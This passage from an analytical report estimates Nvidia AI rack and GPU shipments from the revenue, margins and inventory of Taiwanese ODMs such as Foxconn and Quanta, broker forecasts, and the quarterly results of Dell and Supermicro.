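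| Parts the customer supplies | ODM revenue per GB300 rack | Change | ODM revenue per VR200 rack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (buy-and-sell) | $3,995,000 | | $7,803,000 | |
| GPUs | $1,475,000 | −63% | $3,843,000 | −51% |
| GPUs, CPUs and memory | $921,000 | −77% | $1,662,000 | −79% |
| All parts | $108,000 | −97% | $150,000 | −98% |

If the customer supplies every part, only the ODM's added value is left. For Foxconn, the remaining amount would probably be larger than the table shows, because a customer might supply the GPUs and still buy cooling systems, connectors and other components from Foxconn. Foxconn makes these components itself, and they account for more than half of the rack's content, according to *鴻海AI伺服器營收放大* (謝, 2026), a summary of a broker's report.

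The case in which the customer supplies GPUs, CPUs and memory may be more realistic than the case in which it supplies only GPUs, because when a customer consigns finished computing boards, the ODM's revenue excludes more than the GPUs. The 77% is a rough figure for the GB300, since some of the memory in Morgan Stanley's total may be in parts of the rack other than the computing boards.

Assuming the wrong supply arrangement produces far larger errors than using a slightly wrong price. Revenue of $100 million represents 25 GB300 racks under buy-and-sell, 68 if customers supply the GPUs, and more than 900 if they supply everything.

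An ODM is likely to switch only some projects to customer-supplied parts. The price in the formula should then be the average revenue per rack, which is the full price minus the share of racks affected times the value of the customer's parts in each of those racks. If customers begin to supply the GPUs for 20% of an ODM's GB300 racks, average revenue per rack drops by about 13%, to $3.49 million. If the ODM also ships 20% more racks, its revenue from GB300 racks grows by only 5%.

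Consignment also changes the AI server share. Suppose an ODM gets 68% of its revenue from AI servers, all of them GB300 racks for simplicity. If customers start to supply the GPUs for half of the same number of racks, the company's total revenue falls by 21% and its AI share falls to 59%. An analyst who still uses 68% and $4.0 million per rack gets a rack count that is 21% too low. Correcting only the AI share makes the count 32% too low, because the average revenue per rack has fallen to $2.7 million, so the analyst has to update both figures.

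### Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn in 2026

All three companies have discussed or begun such changes, but none appears to have moved most of its Nvidia business to consignment. Morgan Stanley said in May that a shift was happening slowly as more customers became willing to share the cost of financing expensive parts, but it couldn't tell what proportion of projects would change.

Foxconn was the first ODM to bring up consignment, on its results call for the fourth quarter of 2025. It works both with and without consignment, depending on what the customer wants, according to *Deep Research on AI Server ODMs, Rack-Scale Systems, Liquid Cooling*. According to 謝's summary, consignment is more common in Foxconn's projects with custom accelerators, and GPU projects may adopt it in future.

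A shift towards custom accelerators could therefore increase consignment at Foxconn even if no existing customer changes its contract. In the third quarter of 2026, its shipments of custom-chip servers rose about 150% year on year, while shipments of GPU servers rose about 70%, according to *鴻海Q3營益暴增64%首破千億！雲端占比正式超車消費電子，劉揚偉點名ASIC、CPO成新成長引擎* (郭, 2026). Foxconn expects custom-chip servers to make up at least 40% of its AI server shipments in the long run. If many of those servers remain on consignment, Foxconn's revenue will increasingly understate the number of accelerators it handles. This would matter less for a count of Nvidia GPUs, as long as the analyst correctly excludes the custom-chip business.

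Quanta told investors in May that it expected some projects to move to consignment in the second half of 2026. In November, TVBS still named buy-and-sell as one reason for Quanta's low gross margin in the third quarter. Buy-and-sell was evidently still important that quarter, so the full GB300 price is a reasonable starting point for the calculation above. If some projects had already moved to consignment, the estimate of 4,600 racks would be too low.

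The clearest change was at Wiwynn, which in April 2026 began buying memory for some customers as their agent, so the cost of that memory no longer counts as revenue. *Deep Research on AI Server ODMs, Rack-Scale Systems, Liquid Cooling* notes that rack shipments and margins were improving at the same time.

Even so, Lee reported that Wiwynn's third-quarter revenue reached a record, up 62.9% from a year earlier. Growth on the old basis must have been higher, by an amount that depends on the value of the excluded memory. If that memory would have made up 10% of Wiwynn's revenue on the old basis, growth would have been about 81%. The change also lowers the reported revenue of Wistron, Wiwynn's parent company.

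### Signs of consignment in the accounts

An ODM may not announce exactly when a project changes, but its quarterly accounts can provide evidence, starting with the gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the cost of parts and manufacturing. Removing a part on which the ODM earns little reduces revenue much more than profit, so the margin rises.

Morgan Stanley treats the ODM's added value as its gross profit, which gives a margin of 2.7% on the full price of a GB300 rack, or 7.3% if the customer supplies the GPUs. These percentages are useful mainly for comparison, because the added value presumably has to cover wages and other factory costs.

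Suppose an ODM ships 1,000 GB300 racks a quarter. If customers start supplying the GPUs for half of them, its rack revenue falls by 32%, but its gross profit stays at $108 million and its gross margin rises from 2.7% to 4.0%. If it instead loses 32% of its orders, revenue falls by the same amount, gross profit falls to $74 million, and the margin stays at 2.7%. Gross profit in dollars is therefore a better guide than revenue to whether the ODM is building fewer racks.

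Quanta's gross margin has fallen, as one would expect with more buy-and-sell. It was 5.02% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 7.05% a year earlier, although operating profit reached a record NT$34.2 billion, according to 理財周刊. In the third quarter the margin slipped to 4.8%. TVBS attributes that fall partly to more expensive notebook components and a 17% drop in notebook shipments, so it can't all be due to AI racks.

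Foxconn's figures are less clear. I-Connect007 gives its margins for the last quarter of 2025, 謝 those for the first half of 2026, and 郭 those for the third quarter:

| Quarter | Foxconn gross margin | Foxconn operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5.88% | 3.28% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.1% | 3.75% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 6.02% | 3.83% |

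The operating margin, which also deducts research, sales and administrative costs, has risen steadily. Foxconn's finance chief, 黃德才, attributed the third-quarter improvement to larger scale, which spread these costs over more revenue. Greater automation also helped. Consignment could cause such a rise too, but there is no sign of a large shift to it in the gross margin, which was 0.33 percentage points lower in the third quarter than a year earlier because of product mix and higher material costs.

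A company as large as Foxconn could nevertheless move many racks to consignment with little effect on its overall margin. Its third-quarter revenue was about NT$3,016 billion, and its gross profit was about NT$181.5 billion. NT$100 billion pays for the GPUs in about 1,200 GB300 racks, or 87,000 GPUs. If that amount had dropped out of revenue with no effect on profit, Foxconn's gross margin would have risen only from 6.0% to 6.2%. The same change would have raised Quanta's margin by almost half a percentage point, which would be easier to notice.

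The VR200 makes margins harder to interpret, because an ODM's margin can hold steady even when its arrangement with customers changes. Under buy-and-sell, Morgan Stanley expects the gross margin on a rack to fall from 2.7% for the GB300 to 1.9% for the VR200, because the price rises faster than the ODM's added value. Consignment raises the margin. If an ODM moved from GB300 to VR200 racks while customers began supplying the GPUs for half of them, its margin would be about 2.6%, almost the same as before, and its revenue per rack would be 46% higher, at $5.8 million.

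Inventories are a more direct clue to whether an ODM is using buy-and-sell or consignment. Under buy-and-sell, the ODM's inventory includes every GPU waiting in its factories. Parts on consignment belong to the customer and don't appear in the ODM's inventory. The parts for 1,000 VR200 racks cost roughly $7.7 billion, about twice as much as for 1,000 GB300 racks. If inventory falls while the company reports steady or rising rack shipments, consignment is a likely explanation.

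Analysts usually measure inventory in days, by comparing it with the cost of goods sold. This ratio may not show a switch to consignment, because consignment reduces both figures. Inventory in dollars per rack shipped is a better measure, though it can also be misleading during a product change. For example, ODMs were stocking up on capacitors before Rubin production, and stocks of other new parts may rise for the same reason.

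Working capital is the money tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus what the company owes its suppliers. Foxconn's free cash flow was about minus NT$150 billion in the first half of 2026, which 謝 attributes mainly to higher working capital and NT$80.9 billion of capital spending. On the usual definition of free cash flow, its operations used about NT$69 billion of cash, even though it earned a net profit of about NT$110 billion. Fast-growing companies often use cash while earning a profit if they pay for GPUs before their customers pay for the racks.

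A move to consignment would release some of the cash tied up in chips, since the customer would pay for them from the start. The best evidence of such a move is therefore revenue growing more slowly than rack shipments while gross profit holds up and inventory and working capital fall. Because Foxconn and Quanta publish full accounts only once a quarter, a change in October could distort their monthly sales for several months before these signs appear.

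## Monthly estimates of rack shipments

Neither Foxconn nor Nvidia publishes a regular count of racks, so outsiders rely on estimates from brokers, who write for investors in the manufacturers' shares, and from research firms such as TrendForce. Their analysts combine the revenue arithmetic above with managers' remarks and channel checks (enquiries among suppliers and customers). Morgan Stanley produces monthly estimates of rack output, broken down by ODM. It estimated output of about 8,300 Nvidia racks in April 2026, or roughly 600,000 GPUs.

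### What the manufacturers disclose

Manufacturers mostly give growth rates. Foxconn, for example, reported that its GPU server shipments rose about 70% in the third quarter of 2026, but did not say how many it shipped. ASUS, a smaller Taiwanese server maker, announced in November 2026 that it would ship more Vera Rubin racks that quarter. EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026) notes that ASUS gave no unit target, order count or customer names.

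To turn a growth rate into a count, an analyst needs a count for an earlier period. The Morgan Stanley note *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (Kao, Shih and Yen, 2026) forecast that Foxconn's AI rack shipments would rise 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to about 10,000, which implies about 8,500 in the first quarter. If Foxconn actually shipped 7,500 in the first quarter, the same growth rate gives only 8,850 in the second. An error in the starting count carries into every later quarter until the analyst finds evidence to correct it.

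### How analysts estimate a month's racks

Kao and colleagues used different evidence for each ODM. They attributed Quanta's fall in revenue in April mainly to notebooks, so they kept their estimate of its rack shipments almost unchanged, at about 2,100 compared with 2,100–2,200 in March. For Foxconn, they relied on channel checks, which suggested that shipments were flat at about 3,700 racks.

Wistron mostly ships compute trays, so its figure is an estimate of how many full racks those trays would fill. The estimate was 1,300–1,400 rack equivalents, down from 1,500–1,600 in March. Because the published total includes these equivalents, it is probably higher than the number of finished racks delivered.

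Managers' guidance can also change an estimate. In December 2025 Morgan Stanley cut its forecast for the year from 28,000 racks to 27,300. The bank's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025) attributes the cut mainly to its fourth-quarter forecast for Quanta, which the analysts had revised after the company's results call.

Channel checks can provide information that no company publishes, but suppliers see only part of the chain and their expectations go out of date. In June, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that Nvidia's suppliers expected the product transition to finish that month and business to pick up from the third quarter. In November, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) reported supply constraints on Vera Rubin. An analyst who had spoken to suppliers only in June could easily have overestimated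 VR200 rack shipments.

These methods aren't precise enough to measure small monthly changes. Morgan Stanley's total fell 3% in April, or about 250 racks. At the midpoint of each range, Wistron's trays account for 200 of those racks and Quanta's racks for the other 50. The range for Wistron alone is 100 racks wide, and the true uncertainty is presumably larger, so the fall could easily be an error in the estimates.

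The monthly and quarterly figures can also be hard to reconcile. If Foxconn shipped 3,700 racks in April and 10,000 in the whole quarter, it shipped an average of 3,150 a month in May and June, 15% fewer than in April. Either the analysts expected a drop or they were cautious in their quarterly forecast.

### The series from early 2025 to April 2026

Morgan Stanley writes these notes for clients, and other readers mostly see them in reposts and press reports, so the public series has gaps. The oldest figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* (2025), which took them from a post on X crediting an unnamed American broker, possibly Morgan Stanley. The figures for June and July 2025 come from Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025), and those for the autumn from Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics,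 expected to triple next year?* (2025). The counts for October 2025 and March 2026 are calculated from the percentage change in the following month.

| Period | Racks | GPU packages, at 72 per rack |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 1,000 in total | 72,000 |
| April 2025 | 1,500 | 108,000 |
| June 2025 | 2,500 | 180,000 |
| July 2025 | 2,000 | 144,000 |
| October 2025 | 4,300 | 310,000 |
| November 2025 | 5,500 | 396,000 |
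| March 2026 | 8,600 | 620,000 |
| April 2026 | 8,300 | 598,000 |

The fall of about 500 racks in July 2025 prompted so many questions from investors that Morgan Stanley wrote a separate note about it. A count alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because a missing part, a failed test or a change of model can hold back shipments as much as weaker demand can. The GB200 was still new, and TrendForce (2025) had reported in March that suppliers needed extra time to test and qualify it because of its higher specifications, so uneven output that summer isn't surprising. Monthly output had more than doubled by November, which makes a lasting fall in demand an unlikely explanation.

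The June and July figures cover only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, while the April 2026 total also includes Wiwynn and other manufacturers. These three ODMs accounted for about 7,150 of the 8,300 racks in April 2026. Their output therefore grew about 3.6-fold from July 2025, while the totals in the table rose more than fourfold.

In July 2026 Morgan Stanley still expected ODMs to ship 70,000–80,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that year, up from about 29,000 in 2025, according to 三立新聞網's *GB系列機櫃全年出8萬台！鴻海、廣達、緯創目標價出爐 這檔最受青睞*. This looks low compared with the monthly estimates, which total almost 17,000 racks for March and April. Even if ODMs had shipped none in January and February, they would have needed only about 7,900 a month from May to December to reach 80,000, so the forecast implied that output would fall below April's level. Output could plausibly have fallen late in the year, as VR200 racks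 began to replace the GB300, but Morgan Stanley may also just have been cautious.

Revenue can be used to make rough estimates of shipments after April. Quanta's revenue excluding notebooks was about 8% higher in October than in April. If products and prices stayed the same, that would mean about 2,260 racks in October, up from 2,100 in April. This estimate would be too high if October's sales included even a few of the more expensive VR200 racks.

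### April 2026 in GPUs

Multiplying each ODM's racks by 72 gives the number of GPU packages:

| ODM | Racks or rack equivalents | GPU packages |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | 3,700 | 266,000 |
| Quanta | 2,100 | 151,000 |
| Wistron | 1,300–1,400 | 94,000–101,000 |
| Wiwynn and others | 1,100–1,200 | 79,000–86,000 |
| Total | 8,300 | 598,000 |

The figure of 600,000 depends on several assumptions:

- Each rack or rack equivalent holds 72 GPUs, with no custom boards that carry fewer.
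- The unit is a package. The same racks hold about 1.2 million GPU dies.
- Wistron's trays count as racks. Without them the total is about 500,000 GPUs.
- Morgan Stanley's rack count is correct. An error of 10% would add or remove 60,000 GPUs.

The figure is for factory output, not deployment.

### Comparing the count with Quanta's revenue

Quanta's figures can be used to check whether the rack counts and rack prices are consistent. At Morgan Stanley's price of $3.99 million for a GB300 rack, 2,100 racks would bring in about $8.4 billion, or NT$268 billion at roughly NT$32 to the dollar. That is 79% of Quanta's April revenue. Notebooks, at the NT$12,000 each estimated earlier, account for another 12%, leaving only 9% for ordinary servers, eight-GPU servers, custom-chip servers and everything else Quanta makes.

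This seems too little, and Morgan Stanley itself put all of Quanta's AI servers at 68% of revenue for 2026. Other analysts' forecasts raise the same problem. According to *AI server boom, hyperscaler demand to drive sharp revenue inflection for Quanta* (Sharma, 2026), analysts on average expected Quanta to earn NT$2.5 trillion from AI servers in 2026. Even if all of that came from GB300 racks sold at full price, it would cover only about 1,600 racks a month.

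Cheaper GB200 racks may explain part of the gap. If all 2,100 racks were GB200s, at $3.33 million each, they would make up 66% of April's revenue. Some customers may also have supplied their own parts, or the rack count may be too high. The example in the previous section gave about 4,600 racks for Quanta's third quarter, or about 1,500 a month. That is well below Morgan Stanley's estimate for April, even though Quanta's average monthly revenue was higher in the third quarter. Unless Quanta's product mix changed substantially, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

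Even a close match would have proved little, because Morgan Stanley uses Quanta's monthly revenue to estimate its racks.

### Why firms' totals differ

Morgan Stanley estimates about 29,000 racks for 2025, while KGI estimates 25,000. The difference of 4,000 racks equals 288,000 GPUs. 鉅亨網 reports that JPMorgan estimates 25,000–30,000 "NVL72-equivalent" racks for 2025, about 12,000 of them from Foxconn.

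KGI does not define "rack" alongside its total, but differences in definition could explain the gap. For instance, KGI may exclude trays that Wistron's customers had not yet assembled into racks. Wistron contributed about 10% of the count in April 2025 and 16% in April 2026. Removing 10–16% from 29,000 leaves roughly 24,000–26,000 racks.

Timing at the end of the year could have the same effect. In November 2025 ODMs were producing about 5,500 racks a month, so 4,000 racks is about three weeks of output. If Morgan Stanley counts a rack when the ODM builds it and KGI counts it on delivery three weeks later, many racks built in December would fall into KGI's total for 2026. Few racks built in 2024 would have moved into KGI's 2025 total to offset them, because production had barely begun by the end of 2024.

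Other differences in scope are less likely to explain why KGI's number is lower. KGI's total seems to include more than the three largest ODMs, because KGI describes those three as serving 80–90% of total demand. A count of only those three would still fit KGI's number, since they made 86% of the racks in April 2026 and 86% of 29,000 is about 25,000. Counting each half of a two-cabinet NVL36x2 system as a rack would raise a firm's total, so it can't explain KGI's lower one.

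The two firms may also have made different estimates of the same quantity. Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 rose from 27,300 racks in early December to about 29,000 by the following May. Estimates this uncertain can easily differ by 4,000 racks even when they use the same definition.

For 2026, Morgan Stanley's estimate of GB200 and GB300 rack shipments is 25% higher than KGI's, comparing the midpoints of their ranges. The gap between their totals is smaller, at 70,000–80,000 racks for Morgan Stanley and 65,000–70,000 for KGI, because KGI also counts 5,000–10,000 VR200 racks. Without those, KGI's range is 55,000–65,000. KGI's Chinese edition of the same day gives a total of 60,000–70,000 racks for 2026.

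The date of a forecast also matters. JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 was only 50,000–60,000 racks, but it appears to date from late 2025. Around the same time, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast by 10,000 racks within a month. Wallstreetcn attributes the increase to greater confidence in suppliers' capacity.

### Brokers' business interests

The brokers that estimate rack shipments also recommend shares in the companies that build the racks. Morgan Stanley ranked Wistron first among the three large ODMs, ahead of Foxconn and Quanta, and in July 2026 it advised clients to hold more shares than usual in all three. Its notes disclose that it does or seeks business with companies it covers and may therefore have a conflict of interest. KGI recommended the same three companies and Wiwynn, and discloses that its group may provide services to companies it covers and that its staff may own their shares.

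These interests give brokers a reason to prefer high forecasts. Morgan Stanley has still published bad news, such as the fall in July 2025 and the cut to its forecast that December. Its clients can also compare its estimates with the ODMs' quarterly results, which limits how much its counts can differ from what the companies report. The comparison is less useful for racks than for revenue, because none of these companies regularly publishes a rack count.

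### Racks with other chips

Morgan Stanley's series covers only Nvidia's racks, while KGI also counts racks with custom accelerators. KGI expects Amazon to receive 40,000–50,000 racks of its Trainium3 chip in 2026. For TPU v8, a version of Google's custom accelerator, it forecasts more than 70,000 racks, apparently for 2026 and 2027. It also expects 6,000–10,000 Helios racks, which hold AMD's GPUs, in 2027. Adding these to Nvidia's racks would give a nearly meaningless total, because the racks differ so much in size, price and power.

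KGI's *2025-26 年 ASIC 伺服器市場成長為亮點* (2025) compares several designs. KGI (2026) describes a newer Nvidia rack, the Groq 3 LPX, built to run AI models rather than train them.

| Rack | Accelerators per rack |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200, GB300 or VR200 NVL72 | 72 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 256 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 32 |
| Amazon Trainium3, liquid-cooled (as planned in 2025) | 72 |
| Google TPU v5p and v6 | 64 |
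| Meta Minerva | 16 |
| Microsoft Maia 100 | 32 |

Racks differ in power use, price and width as well as in number of chips. A Trainium2 rack uses about 27 kilowatts, less than a quarter of what an NVL72 rack uses. KGI assumed in 2025 that an Nvidia rack cost $3 million and a custom-chip rack between $50,000 and $600,000. The Helios rack is twice as wide as an ordinary one, so a rack count would be misleading even as a measure of floor space.

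Some of the chip counts per rack are uncertain too. The table uses KGI's figure of 32 for Trainium2, from 16 trays with two chips each, but another table in KGI's report gives 64, possibly because KGI counted two linked racks as one system there.

This uncertainty has a large effect on estimates of Amazon's growth. KGI's forecast for 2026 is about 38% higher than the 30,000–35,000 racks it gives for 2025, comparing the midpoints of the two ranges. The 2025 racks were presumably mostly Trainium2, since KGI had not expected Trainium3 until the second quarter of 2026. Assuming all the 2026 racks hold 72 chips, the number of chips roughly triples if the 2025 racks held 32 each, but grows by only 56% if they held 64.

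Some published totals leave out custom-chip racks without making this clear. Meryl Kao's *Nvidia Corp's GB300 platform to lead AI servers for this year* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast that the GB300 would make up 70–80% of global AI server rack shipments in 2026. But on KGI's figures, all of Nvidia's racks would make up at most 64% of the combined total for Nvidia and Amazon, and including Google's racks would lower that share. TrendForce's percentage therefore probably covers only Nvidia's racks or some other narrow group.

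### Eight-GPU servers

Rack counts also leave out eight-GPU servers, which still held most of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2025. In July of that year, KGI forecast sales of 5.19 million Nvidia GPUs for training AI models, but only 20,000 NVL72 racks. Those racks would hold 1.44 million GPUs, or 28% of the total. The other 3.75 million would fill about 470,000 eight-GPU servers. KGI later raised its rack count for 2025 to 25,000, and Morgan Stanley's is 29,000, but even 29,000 racks would hold only 40% of the GPUs in KGI's July forecast.

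The count therefore covers some manufacturers much better than others. In KGI's 2025 estimates, NVL72 products made up 80–90% of Foxconn's AI server shipments but only 55% of Quanta's, where eight-GPU servers accounted for another 40%. Eight-GPU servers made up more than 90% of GIGABYTE's shipments and more than 80% of Supermicro's, so a count of Nvidia's racks would miss most of the AI servers those two companies sold.

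Nvidia's server sales are shifting towards racks. According to TrendForce's *2026 Global Data Center Trends*, Nvidia sells its racks mainly to large cloud companies and smaller ones that specialise in renting out GPUs. Nvidia's other servers go more to customers that run AI outside large data centres.

As buyers switch from eight-GPU servers to racks, rack shipments grow faster than the total number of GPUs. Suppose Nvidia sold 5.19 million GPUs in 2025, as KGI forecast, with 1.8 million of them in 25,000 racks and 3.4 million in eight-GPU servers. If the number sold in eight-GPU servers stayed the same in 2026 and rack shipments rose by 170% to 67,500, the middle of KGI's range, the total number of GPUs would grow by only about 59%.

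## What Dell and Supermicro results show

Dell's and Supermicro's results cover many of the eight-GPU servers that rack counts leave out. Both American companies disclose more about AI in their quarterly results than the Taiwanese manufacturers do in their monthly reports. Neither routinely publishes the number of servers, racks or GPUs it has sold, so analysts still have to estimate the number of chips from dollar figures.

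### What each company discloses

Dell reports AI server revenue separately, so analysts don't have to estimate it the way they do for Foxconn and Wistron. For the quarter to 30 October 2026, Dell (2026) reported revenue of $22.0 billion from "AI-optimized servers", $15.0 billion from traditional servers and networking, and $4.9 billion from storage. It also publishes the value of new AI server orders and of its backlog, the orders it has accepted but not yet turned into revenue.

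Dell's traditional server category includes some servers that customers use for AI. Servers with ordinary processors for running AI models were the fastest-growing part of that category and sell for about twice as much as a typical business server, according to *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元* (杨, 2026). Excluding them is correct when counting accelerators, but it understates spending on AI.

Supermicro's main figure is its total sales. On investor calls, its executives also give the approximate share of sales from AI, the split between large data-centre customers and other businesses, and the share from any very large customer. They occasionally mention new orders but, unlike Dell, don't publish a regular backlog figure.

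The AI share is also hard to interpret because Supermicro's definition of it isn't fixed. In November 2025 it covered "AI GPU platforms", according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *SMCI Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. By August 2026 the company was using the broader term "AI solutions". On that month's call, transcribed by Forecaster, chief executive Charles Liang said that CPU-based systems would make up 10 to 20 percentage points of an expected 80% AI share.

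In the quarter to September 2026, Supermicro attributed 71% of its $19.9 billion in sales to AI, or $14.2 billion. If 10 to 20 percentage points of that share came from CPU-based systems, GPU systems brought in $10–12 billion.

### Matching fiscal quarters to calendar months

Both companies' latest results belong to "fiscal 2027", but their fiscal years cover different months.

| Company | Fiscal 2027 ends | Latest quarter | Company's name for it | Results published |
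|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | About the end of January 2027 | August–October 2026 | Third quarter | 24 November 2026 |
| Supermicro | 30 June 2027 | July–September 2026 | First quarter | 3 November 2026 |

Supermicro's quarters match calendar quarters, so its latest results cover the same months as Quanta's third quarter. Dell's quarter runs from August to October, so an analyst comparing it with an ODM should add up the ODM's monthly sales for those months. The choice of months makes little difference for Quanta, whose revenue was NT$1,102 billion from August to October and NT$1,116 billion from July to September. Foxconn's revenue was about 12% higher from August to October than from July to September, largely because of new phones. Nvidia's quarters end within a week of Dell's, so their results can be compared without adjustment.

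Supermicro sometimes publishes a preliminary sales figure before its full results. On 20 October 2026, it estimated sales of $18.5–19.5 billion for the quarter that had ended three weeks earlier (Ehsan, 2026, *This One Customer Is Now 44% of Super Micro's Revenue*).

### Dell's AI revenue, orders and backlog

Dell's AI server revenue was $22.0 billion, 291% higher than a year earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about $5.6 billion. Higher prices probably account for part of the increase. Morgan Stanley estimates, for example, that a GB300 rack costs 20% more than a GB200 rack. If Dell had sold only GB200 racks in 2025 and only GB300 racks in 2026, the number of racks sold would have grown by about 226%.

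Dell now expects $78.0 billion of AI server revenue for the fiscal year, up from its earlier forecast of $74.0 billion, according to CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026). That would be 216% more than in the previous year.

New orders in the quarter came to $60.2 billion, and the backlog at the end was $132.3 billion. Dell's announcement doesn't give the backlog at the start of the quarter, but the other three figures imply it:

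> opening backlog + orders − revenue = closing backlog
>
> $94.1 billion + $60.2 billion − $22.0 billion = $132.3 billion

The opening figure of $94.1 billion is correct only if nothing else changed the backlog. Customers can cancel orders, and Dell can change the price of orders it has already accepted, so the full equation has two more terms:

> opening backlog + orders − revenue − cancellations + price changes = closing backlog

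An analyst can test for these changes using the previous quarter's closing backlog. If that backlog was $98 billion, cancellations or price cuts removed $3.9 billion. If it was $90 billion, price increases on existing orders probably added about $4.1 billion. The test gives only the net effect, so it would miss $5 billion of cancellations offset by $5 billion of price increases.

Cancellations can also be hidden in the orders figure. If Dell received $65 billion of new orders and subtracted $4.8 billion of cancellations before publishing the figure, it would report $60.2 billion, and the first equation would still balance.

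Price increases are a particular concern in 2026 because memory has become so expensive. A 5% price increase on the whole opening backlog would add $4.7 billion without adding any GPUs.

At the October quarter's rate of revenue, Dell would need six quarters, or until about April 2028, to clear its backlog. Faster shipments would shorten that time, but some of the ordered servers probably haven't been built yet.

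### Why Supermicro's sales swing so much

Supermicro's quarterly sales have often been far from its own forecasts. The table shows five quarters, with AI sales calculated from the company's approximate figures for AI's share of sales. The December 2025 share comes from MarketBeat's *Super Micro Computer Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, and the latest share from AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*.

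| Quarter ended | Company forecast ($ billion) | Actual sales ($ billion) | AI share | AI sales ($ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6–7 | 5.0 | Over 75% | Over 3.7 | 9.3% |
| December 2025 | 10–11 | 12.7 | Over 90% | Over 11.4 | 6.3% |
| March 2026 | At least 12.3 | 10.2 | Over 80% | Over 8.1 | 9.9% |
| June 2026 | 11–12.5 | 11.1 | 59% | 6.6 | 17.5% |
| September 2026 | 14.5–15.5 | 19.9 | 71% | 14.2 | 12.7% |

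The shortfall in September 2025 was mostly due to a design change. Supermicro (2025) warned in October that upgrades to recently won projects had pushed revenue into the next quarter. On the November call, Liang put the amount at about $1.5 billion and described a last-minute configuration change. The new GPU racks were complex, and the company needed more time to obtain parts, assemble the racks and test them. David Weigand, then its finance chief, also mentioned problems with customer logistics.

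This delay made the next quarter's growth look much faster. Sales rose 153%, from $5.0 billion to $12.7 billion. If the $1.5 billion in delayed sales had arrived on time, sales would have risen 72%, from $6.5 billion to $11.2 billion.

In the June 2026 quarter, some of Supermicro's customers weren't ready to receive their servers, which Liang blamed on power shortages and on cooling and networking problems. This delay was at the customers' sites, whereas the September 2025 delay had held up work on the racks themselves. Supermicro's inventory grew from $11.1 billion to $12.9 billion during the quarter, partly because the company was preparing for higher sales. That inventory probably included GPUs that Nvidia had already sold but nobody was using yet.

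Total sales were a misleading guide to AI server sales in that quarter. Total sales rose 9%, while AI server sales fell by about a fifth or more. The difference came mainly from businesses upgrading ordinary servers and storage. Sales to these customers and through resellers almost doubled, to $5.6 billion.

Supermicro's gross margin is evidence of this change in mix. The company earns a lower margin on large GPU orders than on ordinary servers, and it attributed about three-quarters of the June quarter's margin increase to a better mix of customers and products. A sudden rise in margin at Supermicro more likely means that AI servers made up a smaller share of its sales, whereas at an ODM it could mean that customers had begun to supply the GPUs.

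Supermicro's sales rose 79% in the September 2026 quarter, helped by about $2.3 billion from deployments it had scheduled for earlier periods. If all of that revenue had fallen in the June quarter instead, sales would have grown 31%, from $13.4 billion to $17.6 billion. That is still fast growth, which AlphaSense attributes to large AI data-centre projects moving into production.

Adding two quarters together removes much of the distortion from delayed orders, as long as those orders ship in the next quarter. Supermicro's sales for the June and September quarters of 2026 came to $31.1 billion, compared with $10.8 billion in the same two quarters of 2025.

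The forecasts are a poor substitute for such averages. Supermicro expects $19.5–21.5 billion in the December 2026 quarter and $72–82 billion for the fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026). At the midpoints of both ranges, second-half sales would be about 9% lower than first-half sales. Yet Supermicro assumes that underlying demand will keep growing, and Hess (2026), in *Supermicro eyes faster cash conversion as turnaround times shrink to 74 days*, attributes the cautious outlook to component shortages.

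### A few very large customers

In the December 2025 quarter, one data-centre customer accounted for about 63% of Supermicro's sales, or $8.0 billion. Sales to all other customers were $4.7 billion, slightly less than the company's total sales in the previous quarter, so all of the growth between the two quarters could have come from that one customer.

Supermicro reported that one large data-centre customer accounted for 28% of its sales, or $10.9 billion, in the fiscal year to June 2026. This was almost certainly the same customer that bought $8.0 billion in one quarter, because that amount alone is 20% of the year's sales and the company mentioned no other customer of that size. If so, the customer made nearly three-quarters of its purchases in that quarter and spent about $2.9 billion in the other three.

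Nine customers each spent more than $1 billion with Supermicro that year, up from four the year before. This was diversification in one sense, as Supermicro said, but the largest customer could still determine whether a quarter's sales rose or fell.

A single customer made up 44% of sales in the September 2026 quarter, or about $8.8 billion. Total sales also grew by $8.8 billion from the June quarter, although the customer may have been buying then too. The new finance chief, Mark Long, said one deployment can now be worth more than the company's total quarterly sales a year earlier. He expects sales to remain concentrated while customers complete these projects.

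Sales this concentrated are a weak indicator of the wider market. If one customer finishes a data centre and the next isn't ready, Supermicro's revenue can fall by billions of dollars while demand for AI chips keeps growing. A record quarter may mean only that one company took delivery of a very large order.

### Why orders and backlog aren't chips in use

An order shows that a customer has agreed to buy servers, but the GPUs or the customer's data centre may not exist yet.

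In October 2025, Supermicro had won more than $12 billion of projects whose customers wanted delivery in the December quarter. Less than two weeks later, it forecast total sales of only $10–11 billion for that quarter, so it evidently didn't expect to deliver everything on the requested dates.

Supermicro's later orders were much larger, at more than $60 billion in the June 2026 quarter. Liang estimated that about 70% of this was "pure AI" and the rest was ordinary processors and CPU-based AI systems. By that estimate, about $42 billion of the orders were for servers that a count of accelerators should include.

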